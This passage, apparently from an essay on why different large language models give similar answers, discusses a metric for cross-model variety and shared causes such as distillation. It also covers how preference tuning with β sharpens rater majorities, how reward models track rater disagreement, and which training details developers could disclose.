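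*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers a way to express how much variety a user gains by switching models:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

The three terms are the average distances between random pairs of responses, between different models' responses to the same prompt, and between one model's repeated responses to that prompt. At N = 1, switching models gives no more variety than asking the same one again. N depends heavily on the choice of random pairs. With the similarities from the multilingual study, N would be 0.86 if random pairs had a similarity of 0.11, but 0.47 if pairs of human answers were used instead.

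Even a careful measurement of similarity between models wouldn't reveal its cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds overlapping web text, similar architectures and similar alignment procedures. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, would be enough by itself. If one developer's tuning turns a 60–40 preference into 98–2, and a second developer fine-tunes on that model's answers, the second model will end up near 98–2 even if its developer used no raters and set no β.

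Two developers could also independently produce models that look nearly identical. If 60% of one company's raters and 80% of another's prefer the secular reply, tuning from an even reference policy at β = 0.1 makes the two models give that reply 98% and 99.9999% of the time, despite the 20-point difference between their raters.

Tracing a shared habit to its source requires access to the training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite researchers who did this for stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse, and found 3,053 such stories in one open model's post-training data.

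Jiang and colleagues' tests of reward models come closer to the training signal. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from six leading reward models. The scores followed the averages less closely for responses on which raters disagreed most. Some of this weaker agreement would occur even with a perfect reward model, because disagreement makes the average itself less certain. If the standard deviation of the ratings doubles from 0.7 to 1.4, the standard error of a 25-person average doubles from 0.14 to 0.28. The rest is a fitting error rather than an effect of pooling, since a reward model that pooled ratings accurately should track average opinion on disputed responses too. The study also doesn't connect these reward models to the training of the chatbots it compares.

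### What developers would have to disclose

Even an outsider with both the final model and its reference policy, which is better access than almost anyone gets, can't separate pooling from sharpening using the outputs. As with the checkpoints before and after DPO, a shift from 50–50 to 98–2 in the replies to the grieving user could come from either a modest majority of raters with a small β or near-unanimous raters with a β of 1.

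If we knew β, we could work out the size of the majority, but not how firmly its members held their preference. The reward model never received that information, so no test of the finished model can recover it.

Developers could disclose much of what is missing without releasing the final weights. Publishing β would let outsiders convert a change in log-odds into a reward gap. Reward scores for a fixed set of responses would show whether the trained model matches the reward it was trained to maximize. Intermediate checkpoints, or at least their answers to a public set of questions, would show how much of the change came before preference tuning. To study pooling, outsiders need labels that record which rater made each choice, under pseudonyms and with some questions repeated. Without these labels, they can't tell whether conflicting choices came from different raters or from the same rater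 answering inconsistently.
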